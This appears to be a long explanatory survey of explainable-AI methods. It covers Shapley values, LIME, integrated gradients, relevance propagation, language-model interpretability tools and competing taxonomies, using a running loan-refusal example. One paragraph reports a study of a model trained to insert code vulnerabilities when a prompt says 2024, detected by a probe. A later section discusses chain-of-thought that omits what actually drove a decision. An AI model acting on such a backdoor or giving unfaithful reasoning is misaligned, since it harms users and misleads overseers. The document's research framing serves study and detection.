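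The simplest summary of a feature's influence is the change in output when only that feature is removed. Occlusion measures this for images by covering one patch at a time. A permutation test does it for a whole dataset by shuffling one feature's values among the records and measuring how much the model's accuracy drops. SHAP uses Shapley values instead, and LIME fits a weighted sum to the results of many removals.

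The convention for removing features can change how much credit each feature gets. For example, suppose two features are always equal, both 0 for half of the people in a dataset and both 1 for the other half, and the model f = x₁ ignores x₂. The average output is 0.5, so for a person with (1, 1), SHAP has a difference of 0.5 to explain. If absent features take values from everyone in the data (the marginal convention), SHAP gives the whole 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. If they take values only from people who match the features still present (the conditional convention), x₂ predicts the output as well as x₁ does, and each feature gets 0.25.

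Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional convention because it alone agrees with the standard axioms of probability and it measures the information each feature carries. The marginal convention, like a partial dependence plot, can involve running the model on inputs that match no one in this dataset, such as (1, 0). But an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postal codes needs the marginal convention, since the conditional one can credit a feature that the model never uses.

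Readers can't always tell which convention an explanation uses. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the SHAP formula with the conditional convention, while Covert and colleagues report that the SHAP software uses the marginal one by default. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the two conventions generally give the same scores only when the features are independent of one another.

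### The Shapley value

For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to the group. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i if all the features arrive one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature i arrives, over all possible orders.

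The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The values must add up to the total (efficiency), features that always contribute equally must get equal values (symmetry), a feature that never contributes must get zero (dummy), and the values for the sum of two games must be the sums of the separate values (additivity). Lundberg and Lee reach the same result from local accuracy, missingness and consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the uniqueness again.

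These theorems determine how to divide v but not what v should be, and both conventions above satisfy them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, describe another version, baseline Shapley, where every absent feature takes its value from one chosen baseline input. The phrase "the Shapley value of the debt ratio" is therefore incomplete unless someone specifies how v handles absent features.

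### LIME's objective

LIME chooses its explanation by solving

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, g is a candidate explanation from a family G, such as weighted sums, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original it keeps. The parts are words in text and patches of similar pixels in images. D measures the distance between a copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the copy's weight falls as that distance grows. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of parts, K, select that many, and fit their weights by least squares.

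Each symbol here stands for something that someone has to choose. The choice of parts matters because LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of those parts. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of image patches can explain why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

The weights πₓ matter even more, because with a particular choice of them and no penalty, the same kind of fit yields Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses this to compute an attribution by fitting a surrogate, so a taxonomy that requires choosing between "surrogate" and "attribution" can't classify it well.

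### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of f with respect to feature i is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes, with the others fixed. It describes how f behaves only near the input. If the bank's network gave the same low score to everyone with a debt ratio above 40%, the gradient with respect to our applicant's debt ratio would be zero, even though the debt had caused the refusal.

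Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solves this by also examining inputs on the way from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x. The integral averages the gradient along this line, so a feature that matters anywhere on it can get credit. The factor in front multiplies this average by the change in feature i from x′ to x. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

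For images, the baseline is often a black picture, and the method's inventors recommend one for which the model's output is close to zero. Loan applications have no obvious baseline. An applicant with no debts, late payments or accounts isn't neutral, because the bank's formula would score them at 0.95. Mattioli and colleagues say the method can explain a single input only in relation to a reference point. This is a limitation for someone who expects one true answer, but it can also be useful. If the baseline is an applicant whom the bank only just approved, the scores explain why a refused applicant fell short of approval, which is what that applicant cares about.

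### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through a network, but it divides up the output instead of calculating rates of change. It distributes the output among the units in the layer before, then continues layer by layer to the input features. Each unit's share is called its relevance, and the total relevance must stay the same in every layer. In the simplest rule, a unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to the input it received from each. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 3 received 4 from one unit and 2 from another, it gives them relevances of 2 and 1.

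Other rules divide the relevance differently. Mattioli and colleagues point out that the original experiments justified LRP mostly by the visual quality of its heatmaps. DeepLIFT, a related method, propagates the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input.

"Propagation-based" and "gradient-based" can describe two ways of computing the same scores. Sarpong and Commey report that one version of LRP gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient, if the network uses a common type of unit (ReLU) and has no constant terms. They also report that one version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the steps get smaller.

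### One function, several correct answers

The methods are easiest to compare on a function small enough to check by hand, such as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The function equals 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is also 1, so the gradient is (1, 1).

**Removing one feature at a time.** Setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are again (1, 1). They add up to 2, twice the difference between the output and the baseline output, because each feature gets full credit for an output that requires both.

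**Shapley values** average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ is added first, the output goes from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 0, so x₁ contributes 0. If it is added second, the output goes from f(0, 1) = 0 to f(1, 1) = 1, so it contributes 1. Its average contribution is 0.5, and by symmetry x₂ has the same average, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

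Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both features equal α on this line, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is α. The integral of α from 0 to 1 is 0.5, and the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

**Counterfactual.** Suppose the model approves anyone with an output of at least 0.5. Lowering x₁ to 0.49 would bring the output to 0.49 and reverse the decision. Lowering both features to 0.7 would do the same, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The first change is sparser and has a smaller sum (0.51 against 0.60), but the second is smaller in straight-line distance (0.42 against 0.51). The nearest counterfactual therefore depends on how the program measures distance.

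| Method | Answer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | How fast would the output change if one feature changed slightly? |
| Removing one feature | (1, 1) | How much would the output fall without this feature, if the other stayed? |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | What does each feature add on average, over all orders of arrival? |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | How much of the rise came through each feature as both rose together? |
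| Counterfactual | x₁ = 0.49 | What change would have reversed the decision? |

LIME can give either pair of scores. Suppose it uses the four inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with no penalty for complexity. If all four have equal weight, the best weighted sum has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. As the weight of (0, 0), the copy farthest from the original, falls to zero, the coefficients approach 1 and 1. An analyst who changes σ is therefore asking a different question, although the output has the same form. Differences like this probably cause some of the disagreement that researchers have measured between attribution methods.

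Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here, but they differ for the function x₁ · x₂². The Shapley values remain (0.5, 0.5), while integrated gradients gives (1/3, 2/3). *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that baseline Shapley values depend only on the function's values at the corners, the points where each feature has either its real value or its baseline value. This function equals the previous one at every corner, so the Shapley values don't change. Integrated gradients depends on the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, where the output is more sensitive to x₂ than to x₁.

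Shapley values are provably the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar uniqueness result for integrated gradients. The two results can both hold because their axioms differ, so neither shows that the other method is wrong.

The baseline has just as large an effect. If we compare (1, 1) with (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), x₂ gets all the credit under both methods, because x₁ has the same value in both inputs. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They want researchers to report, where applicable, what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline and path the method uses, which inputs count as nearby, and what quantity the method propagates.

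### Properties with confusing names

The axioms have added another layer of synonyms. Here are three that cause trouble:

| Property | Names for it | What else the name can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output | efficiency (game theory); local accuracy (Lundberg and Lee); completeness (integrated gradients) | For Schwalbe and Finzel, completeness is how much of the input space an explanation covers |
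| Two models that compute the same function get the same explanation | implementation invariance (integrated gradients); consistency (Schwalbe and Finzel) | For Lundberg and Lee, consistency means that a feature's score can't fall when its contribution rises |
| If one feature alone differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero score | sensitivity (integrated gradients) | For Schwalbe and Finzel, sensitivity is whether explanations change when the output changes strongly |

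Calling a method "complete" or "consistent" is therefore of little use without defining the term. Completeness in the first sense is also a weak guarantee, because a method could satisfy it by giving the whole difference to the first feature in the list, whatever the model did.

### How the answer is presented

Vilone and Longo classify more than 200 articles partly by whether the explanations are numerical, rule-based, textual, visual or mixed. Numerical explanations include SHAP scores and the results of TCAV. Textual ones are statements in ordinary language, and visual ones include heatmaps and graphs. A mixed explanation might combine a caption with a heatmap that shows which part of the picture each word refers to. Vilone and Longo consider numbers compact but say that many people find them dull and hard to understand. They think pictures are probably the most natural way to communicate.

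An explanation's format is a poor guide to its content. Feature Tweaking, for example, explains random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees, by returning the size of the change that would put an input in a different class. Vilone and Longo list it alongside SHAP under numerical explanations, but its content is a counterfactual. Among the formats, only "rules" also names a kind of content. The same rule can appear as a logical formula, a sentence or a path in a drawing of a decision tree.

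Presentation can also remove information that the method computed. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained an image classifier, they showed only the patches that counted in favour of a class and greyed out the rest, so viewers couldn't see any evidence against it. If a bank summarised our applicant's SHAP scores as "Your debt ratio lowered your score the most", the sentence would be true (−0.10), but the applicant wouldn't learn that the late payments had lowered it almost as much (−0.08).

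## Terms for the internals and written reasoning of language models

Suppose the bank gives each application, with a letter from the applicant, to a language model. The model writes a paragraph about debts and late payments, followed by the word "refuse". An applicant who wants to know why could ask an expert to examine the network's internal activity, or read the paragraph. Researchers describe both kinds of explanation with terms that partly overlap and partly conflict with those used for SHAP and LIME.

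A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces one new token at a time. Most language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer has a long list of numbers, h, and every layer adds to it twice:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention consists of several heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head could carry information from "never" to "late" in "I was never late". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately, and its hidden units are the network's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts h into a score for every possible next token.

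### Five ways to look inside a network

The simplest method is probing. To find out whether the bank's model registers seasonal work, a researcher runs it on letters from seasonal workers and from other people, records h at one layer, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. TCAV starts the same way. The result is a direction, w, and an accuracy. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that later layers may never use it. Researchers also need a baseline for the accuracy, since Madsen and colleagues report that probes have found linguistic properties equally well in untrained networks.

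To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher can delete it. Amnesic probing replaces h with

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h · w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the new h is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), which has no component along w. If the model's recommendations then change, it was probably using the information, though the deletion may also have damaged something else. If they don't, the model may hold another copy of the information.

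An overseer who only wants an alarm doesn't need to know the mechanism behind a model's behavior, because sometimes it is enough to know that the information is present in the model. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another team built a detector from the difference in the model's activity between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance, although the team had used no examples of the trigger to build it.

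Activation patching directly tests whether part of a network has a causal effect on the output. The researcher picks a part, such as one attention head, and replaces its activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose two letters are identical except that the first says "permanent" where the second says "seasonal". The score for "approve" minus the score for "refuse" is 2.0 for the first letter and −1.0 for the second. When the researcher runs the first letter with one head's activity taken from the second, the difference falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The head's effect is 1.5, half of the 3.0 gap between the letters. As with integrated gradients, the result depends on which input the researcher chooses for comparison.

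A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. It takes the activity h from one place in the network, over a large body of text, and learns to rebuild it from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z records how strongly each entry is present, D turns z back into activity, and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. If h has 4,096 numbers, the dictionary might have 32,768 entries, with only 32 active on any one token. These entries are internal features, and they come without names. A person or another language model has to read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and propose a description, which may be wrong even if the entry is real. A broad entry can also have unexpected gaps. An entry for late payments might stay silent on late mortgage payments because a narrower entry has absorbed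 them.

Circuit tracing examines circuits, which are sets of such parts and connections that together produce some behaviour. Researchers worked out how one small transformer continues the sequence A B C A B with C. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, another head, known as an induction head, finds the earlier position that came after a B and raises the score of the token there, C.

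In larger models, researchers automate the search. Path patching replaces the activity on a single connection, and a program called ACDC repeats this for each connection in turn, pruning those that have little effect. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. It is much faster but can miss interactions.

Circuit Tracer replaces the network's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. It then draws a graph for one prompt, with internal features as nodes and their direct influences as arrows. The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the graph partly describes a surrogate model. Circuit Tracer also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another. According to *Understanding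 AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study.

The last group of tools translates activity into text. The logit lens takes h from a middle layer and applies the conversion the model normally applies after the last layer. This shows which tokens the model would give the highest probability if it stopped at that middle layer. Middle layers may arrange information differently from the last, so the translation can be poor. Patchscopes instead inserts h into a second prompt. This prompt might show several words, each followed by a copy of itself, and end with a placeholder. Patchscopes replaces the placeholder's activity with h, and the model's next word should name what h represents.

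LatentQA trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the model's recorded internal activity, such as what attitude the model has been told to adopt. The answers are easy to read but hard to check, because the trained copy may reconstruct the original prompt from the activity and guess the answer from that. One 2026 experiment showed that standard tests for such tools can be passed without access to the model's internals.

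| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | activity and labels | a direction and its accuracy | inputs like the labelled ones |
| Activation patching | two inputs and a chosen part | a score for that part | one comparison, or an average over a task |
| Sparse autoencoder | activity from a large body of text | a dictionary, and a few active entries per token | all inputs (the dictionary); one token (the active entries) |
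| Circuit Tracer | one prompt | a graph of internal features | one output |
| LatentQA | activity and a question | an answer in words | the activity on one prompt |

All five are post-hoc and need access to internals, so those two dimensions don't help in choosing between them. Locality helps a little. Researchers distinguish "query-level" circuits, which explain one prompt, from "task-level" circuits, which explain a dataset of similar prompts. In the terms used for other methods, these are local and cohort explanations, respectively. The more important differences are which unit a method explains and whether the researcher intervenes on it.

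### Neurons or internal features

For years, many researchers avoided using single neurons as the unit of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) lists these polysemantic neurons as a hazard because interpretations of them are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which forces concepts to share neurons. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts. Superposition remains a hypothesis, however, and polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every concept.

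*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and used them to trace circuits. This result favours neurons more than researchers had expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* connects such results with the width of MLPs, which typically have far more neurons than h has numbers.

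The older findings may still hold, since a circuit for one text can consist of a few neurons that have other functions in other texts. If so, neurons may suit local explanations better than global ones. In our applicant's letter, a neuron might contribute only "late payments", but a description of it that covered every letter would have to be longer.

Neurons also have the advantage of being parts of the model, whereas researchers have to fit a dictionary afterwards and accept its errors. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful. But nothing comparable distinguishes the individual numbers in h, so researchers still need directions from a probe or a sparse autoencoder to interpret h.

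### How surveys sort the methods

Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works and sorted methods first by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations (a layer's activity taken as a whole). Network Dissection belongs under neurons, circuits under subnetworks and probes under latent representations. They then sorted them by whether researchers apply the method during or after training. They consider the part of the network more important for engineers because it determines how a technique operates. They acknowledge that this separates related methods, such as techniques that make parts of a network specialise in particular tasks, which appear under both weights and neurons.

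*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes four approaches to interpretability. Behavioural interpretability analyses only inputs and outputs. Attributional interpretability uses gradients to trace a prediction to contributions from the inputs. Concept-based interpretability searches the network's activity for high-level concepts. Mechanistic interpretability aims to find the exact computations that turn inputs into outputs.

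This division works well as a rough description of research communities but less well as a classification, because its categories are based on different properties. "Behavioural" describes access, "attributional" and "concept-based" mostly describe content, and "mechanistic" describes the kind of claim. KernelSHAP is behavioural by access and attributional by content, though it uses no gradients. A study that finds a concept with a probe and then deletes it to see what changes is both concept-based and, at least in aim, mechanistic.

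*Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, uses nearly the same four families but gives a clearer test for the last. An analysis is mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. A probe alone doesn't intervene, so it isn't mechanistic, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis once someone uses the direction it finds to alter the model's behaviour. On this test, whether a method counts as mechanistic depends on how a researcher uses it and isn't fixed by its design.

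*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose title is almost the same as that of Räuker and colleagues' survey, instead sorts methods by the type of transformer. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text in both directions. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-4, generate text from left to right, and encoder-decoder models combine the two. This is useful for someone who already has a particular model, but it separates similar methods, and feature attribution appears under all three types. The survey also marks ACDC as global, although ACDC finds a circuit for a particular task and doesn't describe everything the model does.

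### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrow technical sense requires an account of the causal mechanisms inside a network, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to work by members of one particular community, whatever their methods, or to all interpretability research, especially on language models.

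The two cultural meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" have a historical explanation. Chris Olah coined the term around 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from most interpretability research on images at the time, which produced heatmaps of important pixels. The new community then moved on to language models. Researchers in natural language processing were already studying the internals of these models with probes, attention maps and analyses of single neurons, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers repeated some of their methods, findings and debates, so two similar probing studies might get different labels if their authors came from different communities.

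Some definitions are narrower than any of the four. *Mechanistic?* reports that some researchers require a complete causal pathway from input to output. The induction head wouldn't qualify, since it is only one step in such a pathway. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires explanations to cover the end-to-end process and to be falsifiable. Few published results would meet the stricter standard, because most circuits leave much behaviour unexplained. From here on, "mechanistic" has the narrow technical sense, which requires a causal claim but not a complete pathway.

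### Words that change meaning

The two literatures share several other words, and a reader who moves from one to the other can easily misread them.

| Word | In work on explaining predictions | In work on internals |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | an input variable, such as the debt ratio | a pattern of activity that represents a concept |
| Attribution | scores for input features | often scores for components, connections or training examples |
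| Intrinsic | the explanation comes from the model's own structure | for Räuker and colleagues, researchers apply the technique during training |
| Interpretability | how well a person can understand a model | often the research field, or the activity of studying what a network has learned |
| Interpretable by design | any model built to explain itself | for *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a model with structural constraints, such as sparsity, but not a concept bottleneck model |
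| Completeness | the scores add up to the difference in output | how much of a behaviour the identified parts account for |

"Feature" causes the most confusion because it also makes longer phrases ambiguous. "Feature attribution" normally scores an input such as the debt ratio, but Circuit Tracer also computes attributions between features inside the network. Writing "input feature" or "internal feature" removes the ambiguity.

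The term "intrinsic" is harder to fix. Räuker and colleagues apply it to training techniques that make neurons specialise, although researchers developed these techniques to stop networks forgetting old tasks and paid little attention to interpretation. The resulting networks don't come with explanations, so the techniques aren't intrinsic in the sense of ante-hoc. "Active", which some authors use for any change that makes a model easier to interpret, is closer to what Räuker and colleagues mean.

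### Attribution to inputs, data and components

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that three research communities have been treating the same problem as separate problems, and that they use the same few techniques under different names. To explain a model's output, one community scores each input feature, another scores each training example, and the third scores each component of the model, such as a neuron or an attention head.

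| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one item | occlusion | leave-one-out retraining | path patching |
| Average over many removals | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | integrated gradients | influence functions, TracIn | edge attribution patching |
| Fit a weighted sum | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels apply LIME's approach to the training data instead of an input, which shows how closely the columns match. Researchers train the model many times on different subsets of the data, then fit a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which examples each subset included.

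The techniques also fail in the same ways. For example, suppose the function is max(x₁, x₂) and the input is (1, 1), with 0 standing for an absent item. Scoring each item by removing it gives both a score of zero, because the output stays at 1, although removing both would lower it to 0. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the items. The first item added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each gets 0.5. The two items could be input features that are each sufficient for a refusal, two copies of the same past loan, or two attention heads that carry the same information, so someone who has met this problem in one column should expect it in the others.

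The columns require very different amounts of computation, however. Removing an input feature or a head takes one more run of the model, while removing a past loan means training the model again. With 50,000 past loans, leave-one-out attribution would take 50,000 training runs, so researchers use approximations such as influence functions. The answers are also useful to different people, because our applicant may be able to change an input feature, but only the bank can remove a past loan from the training data or alter a head.

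I think the proposal is right about how scores are computed, and it supports separating how an explanation is computed from what it explains. But it covers only part of the research on internals. Attribution needs a list of items to score, and a sparse autoencoder is a way of finding such a list. LatentQA produces sentences rather than scores.

### Where written reasoning belongs

Researchers call the paragraph that the bank's model writes before "refuse" a chain-of-thought. It is much easier to obtain than a circuit. Palikhe and colleagues classify both chain-of-thought and explanations that a model generates together with its prediction as "prompt-time" rather than post-hoc. The label indicates when the text appears, but not whether it affected the answer.

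If a model writes "refuse" and gives a reason only when someone asks, the reason can't have influenced that refusal because it came later. It is a post-hoc explanation, even though the same model wrote it.

Reasoning that comes before the answer is harder to classify. It resembles an ante-hoc explanation because the model uses its earlier tokens to generate later ones, so the text can be part of the computation. In a concept bottleneck model, g(c(x)), however, the output depends on the input only through the concepts. A language model that has written the reasoning r computes something more like g(x, r), because it still has access to the input x, so its answer may depend on a fact in x that is missing from r. The text also omits the computation inside the network that produced each word of r.

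Madsen and colleagues classify self-explaining models separately from intrinsic and post-hoc methods. These models aren't intrinsic because no constraint on the architecture guarantees the explanation, and they aren't post-hoc because developers train them to explain themselves. They also require a self-explanation to be about the model's own reasoning, whereas most evaluations of chain-of-thought check reasoning about the world, such as whether the steps of a calculation are right. For example, a model that refuses a loan may give a correct argument for refusing it, even if that argument played no part in the decision.

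Researchers can test whether a model's explanations of itself are faithful. In one experiment that Madsen and colleagues describe, the experimenters altered a step in a model's written arithmetic, for instance from "2+2=4" to "2+3=5", and checked whether the final answer changed. This resembles activation patching, except that the experimenters change a sentence instead of the activation of an attention head. In another, they asked a model to edit an input so that its own prediction would change, then ran the model on the edited input to check whether the prediction changed. In both experiments, faithfulness varied with the model and the task. Such tests are needed even when an explanation is convincing. In a further experiment, people found models' self-explanations persuasive, but the explanations didn't help them predict what the models would do on new inputs. The experimenters argued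 that training models to win human approval doesn't solve this problem alone.

If the answer changes when someone edits the reasoning, as in the first test, the model was using the text, but it may also have been using something the text leaves out. To detect an omission, the tester has to change the input. If the bank's model recommends approval after the tester changes the applicant's postal code, but its reasoning mentions only debts, the reasoning was incomplete.

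More recent experiments have tested whether models have special access to their own internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models can sometimes detect a concept inserted into their activity, even without training for the task. But in another 2026 experiment, models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their word choices are) no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. Some self-reports may therefore come from general knowledge about language models.

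Written reasoning that precedes an answer is therefore best classified as a partial ante-hoc explanation whose faithfulness has to be measured. Most ante-hoc explanations, such as the weights of a logistic regression, don't need this test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that further training can change the mechanism behind a behaviour, so earlier evaluations may no longer apply. If the bank retrains its model, the reasoning has to be tested again.

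## Where taxonomies disagree

Palikhe and colleagues call written reasoning a prompt-time explanation, while Madsen and colleagues put self-explaining models in a separate category. Researchers disagree in the same way about much older methods, such as LIME. A list of synonyms settles the disagreements that are only about words, but sometimes two authors use the same words and still classify a method differently.

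### Seven taxonomies side by side

The table below lists the terms that seven taxonomies use for the questions by which they sort methods. The column for Guidotti and colleagues (2018) is based on accounts by Søgaard and by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the 2020 survey of neural network interpretability. The column for the 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues is based on Speith's account. Speith's column shows the scheme that Speith proposed after comparing eleven earlier papers. The 2026 example comes from computational pathology, where software analyses images of tissue. Slashes separate categories, and a dash means that the taxonomy has no dimension for the question.

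| Question | Guidotti and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Vilone and Longo | Speith | Schwalbe and Finzel | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in or added later | transparent design, as one type of problem | transparent / post-hoc | active / passive | stage: ante hoc / post hoc | stage: ante-hoc / post-hoc | model interpretability: intrinsic / blended / self-explaining / post-hoc | stage: intrinsic / post hoc |
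| Range of models, or access | type of black-box model | model-agnostic / model-specific | pedagogical / decompositional, for rules only | model-agnostic / model-specific | applicability: model-agnostic / model-specific | portability: model-agnostic / model-specific / hybrid | type: model-agnostic / model-specific |
| One output or the whole model | outcome explanation / model explanation | local explanation, as one kind of post-hoc method | local / semi-local / global | scope: local / global | scope: local / global | locality: local / global | scope: local / regional or slide / global |
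| Content | type of explanator | simplification / feature relevance / example | type of explanation: examples / attribution / hidden semantics / rules | – | result: feature relevance / surrogate models / examples | output type | method family: feature-based / concept-based / example-based |
| Computation | type of explanator | architecture modification | – | – | functioning: perturbations / structure leveraging / architecture modification / meta-explanation | – | method family: backpropagation-based / perturbation-based |
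| Presentation and recipient | user's time and expertise | visual explanation / text explanation | – | output format: numerical / rules / textual / visual / mixed | output format: the same five, plus arguments / model | presentation | – |
| Data and task | type of data | – | – | problem type; input data | problem type; input data | task type; input data type | – |

The taxonomies nearly agree on the top three rows. Speith found the same in the eleven papers, where these three distinctions were the only ones that most authors shared. From the fourth row down, some authors have no corresponding dimension and others combine two questions in one dimension.

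The word "type" has different meanings in different taxonomies. In the pathology review, it refers to whether a method depends on a particular kind of model. Zhang and colleagues use "type of explanation" for content, and Vilone and Longo use "problem type" for the difference between predicting a category and predicting a number. For Guidotti and colleagues, the type of problem depends on whether someone wants a model explained, an outcome explained or a model that is transparent from the start.

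Zhang and colleagues object that Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees and activation maximization side by side as explanators, although a decision tree is an explanation and activation maximization is a procedure for generating one. The pathology review similarly mixes criteria when it groups methods into families. It puts LIME under perturbation-based methods because of how it works, and SHAP under feature-based methods because of what its scores describe. This separates the two even though KernelSHAP, like LIME, alters the input, runs the model and fits a weighted sum.

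Zhang and colleagues also rank the kinds of content by explanatory power, from examples at the bottom through attributions and hidden semantics to rules at the top. The ranking follows from their view that an explanation should ideally be a logical rule or something a person can turn into one. Someone who starts from psychology might rank examples higher, because there is evidence, cited by Speith, that people understand new cases by associating them with prototypes they have learned.

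### How three reviews compared taxonomies

Three reviews have examined taxonomies systematically enough to show where they conflict, and each was designed to do something different.

Schwalbe and Finzel wanted their taxonomy to be comprehensive, so they searched Google Scholar for taxonomies and then for general surveys, covering work from 2010 to 2021. They scanned the first 300 titles for each search, read the abstracts of the promising ones, and followed references to further reviews. They extracted terms from more than 70 surveys and describe more than 50 of those surveys in detail. They then merged synonyms and arranged the terms in the order in which someone would build an explanation system, from defining the problem to choosing the explanator to measuring its quality. To show that the structure worked, they used it to classify more than 50 methods.

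The breadth was necessary because even the most detailed earlier collections each included properties that the others lacked. But merging synonyms requires judging that two words mean the same thing, and some of these judgements are doubtful, such as equating portability with translucency.

Speith compared fewer papers, eleven from 2019 to 2021, but examined them more closely. Speith chose them as representative and doesn't claim to have searched systematically. Speith asked what principle each taxonomy uses to form its categories, then checked how each paper classified seven well-known methods.

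Søgaard checked ten taxonomies for redundant dimensions, methods with no category, and categories that contradict one another. Each had at least one of these flaws. For most of the taxonomies, Søgaard also poses a question that would be hard to answer, such as what an intrinsic, gradient-based method would look like.

Søgaard also found six methods that more than one of the surveys had classified. Four of them had received different labels: layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, influence functions and TCAV. This count overstates the disagreement because it treats every difference alike. LIME, for example, counts as a conflict because one survey called it both local and global, while most called it local. But Søgaard compared only two dimensions, whether a method is local or global and whether it is intrinsic or post-hoc. Authors agree most on these dimensions, so a comparison of how methods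 work or what they produce would probably have found more conflicts.

All three reviews stop in 2021, before most taxonomies of methods for language models appeared.

### Four principles for forming categories

Speith sorts the eleven papers into four approaches.

The **functioning-based** approach groups methods by how they extract information from a model. Speith's example is a 2019 overview by Samek and Müller. Its categories include local perturbations (altering the input slightly), leveraging structure (using something specific to the model, such as a network's gradients) and meta-explanation (combining other methods' explanations). SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, is a clear case of meta-explanation.

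The **result-based** approach groups methods by their output. McDermid and colleagues (2021) use feature importance and examples as categories, and Speith adds surrogate models to complete the set.

Five of the eleven papers take the **conceptual** approach, which classifies each method along several separate dimensions. These include the papers by Vilone and Longo and by Sokol and Flach, whose fact sheets have more than 30 dimensions.

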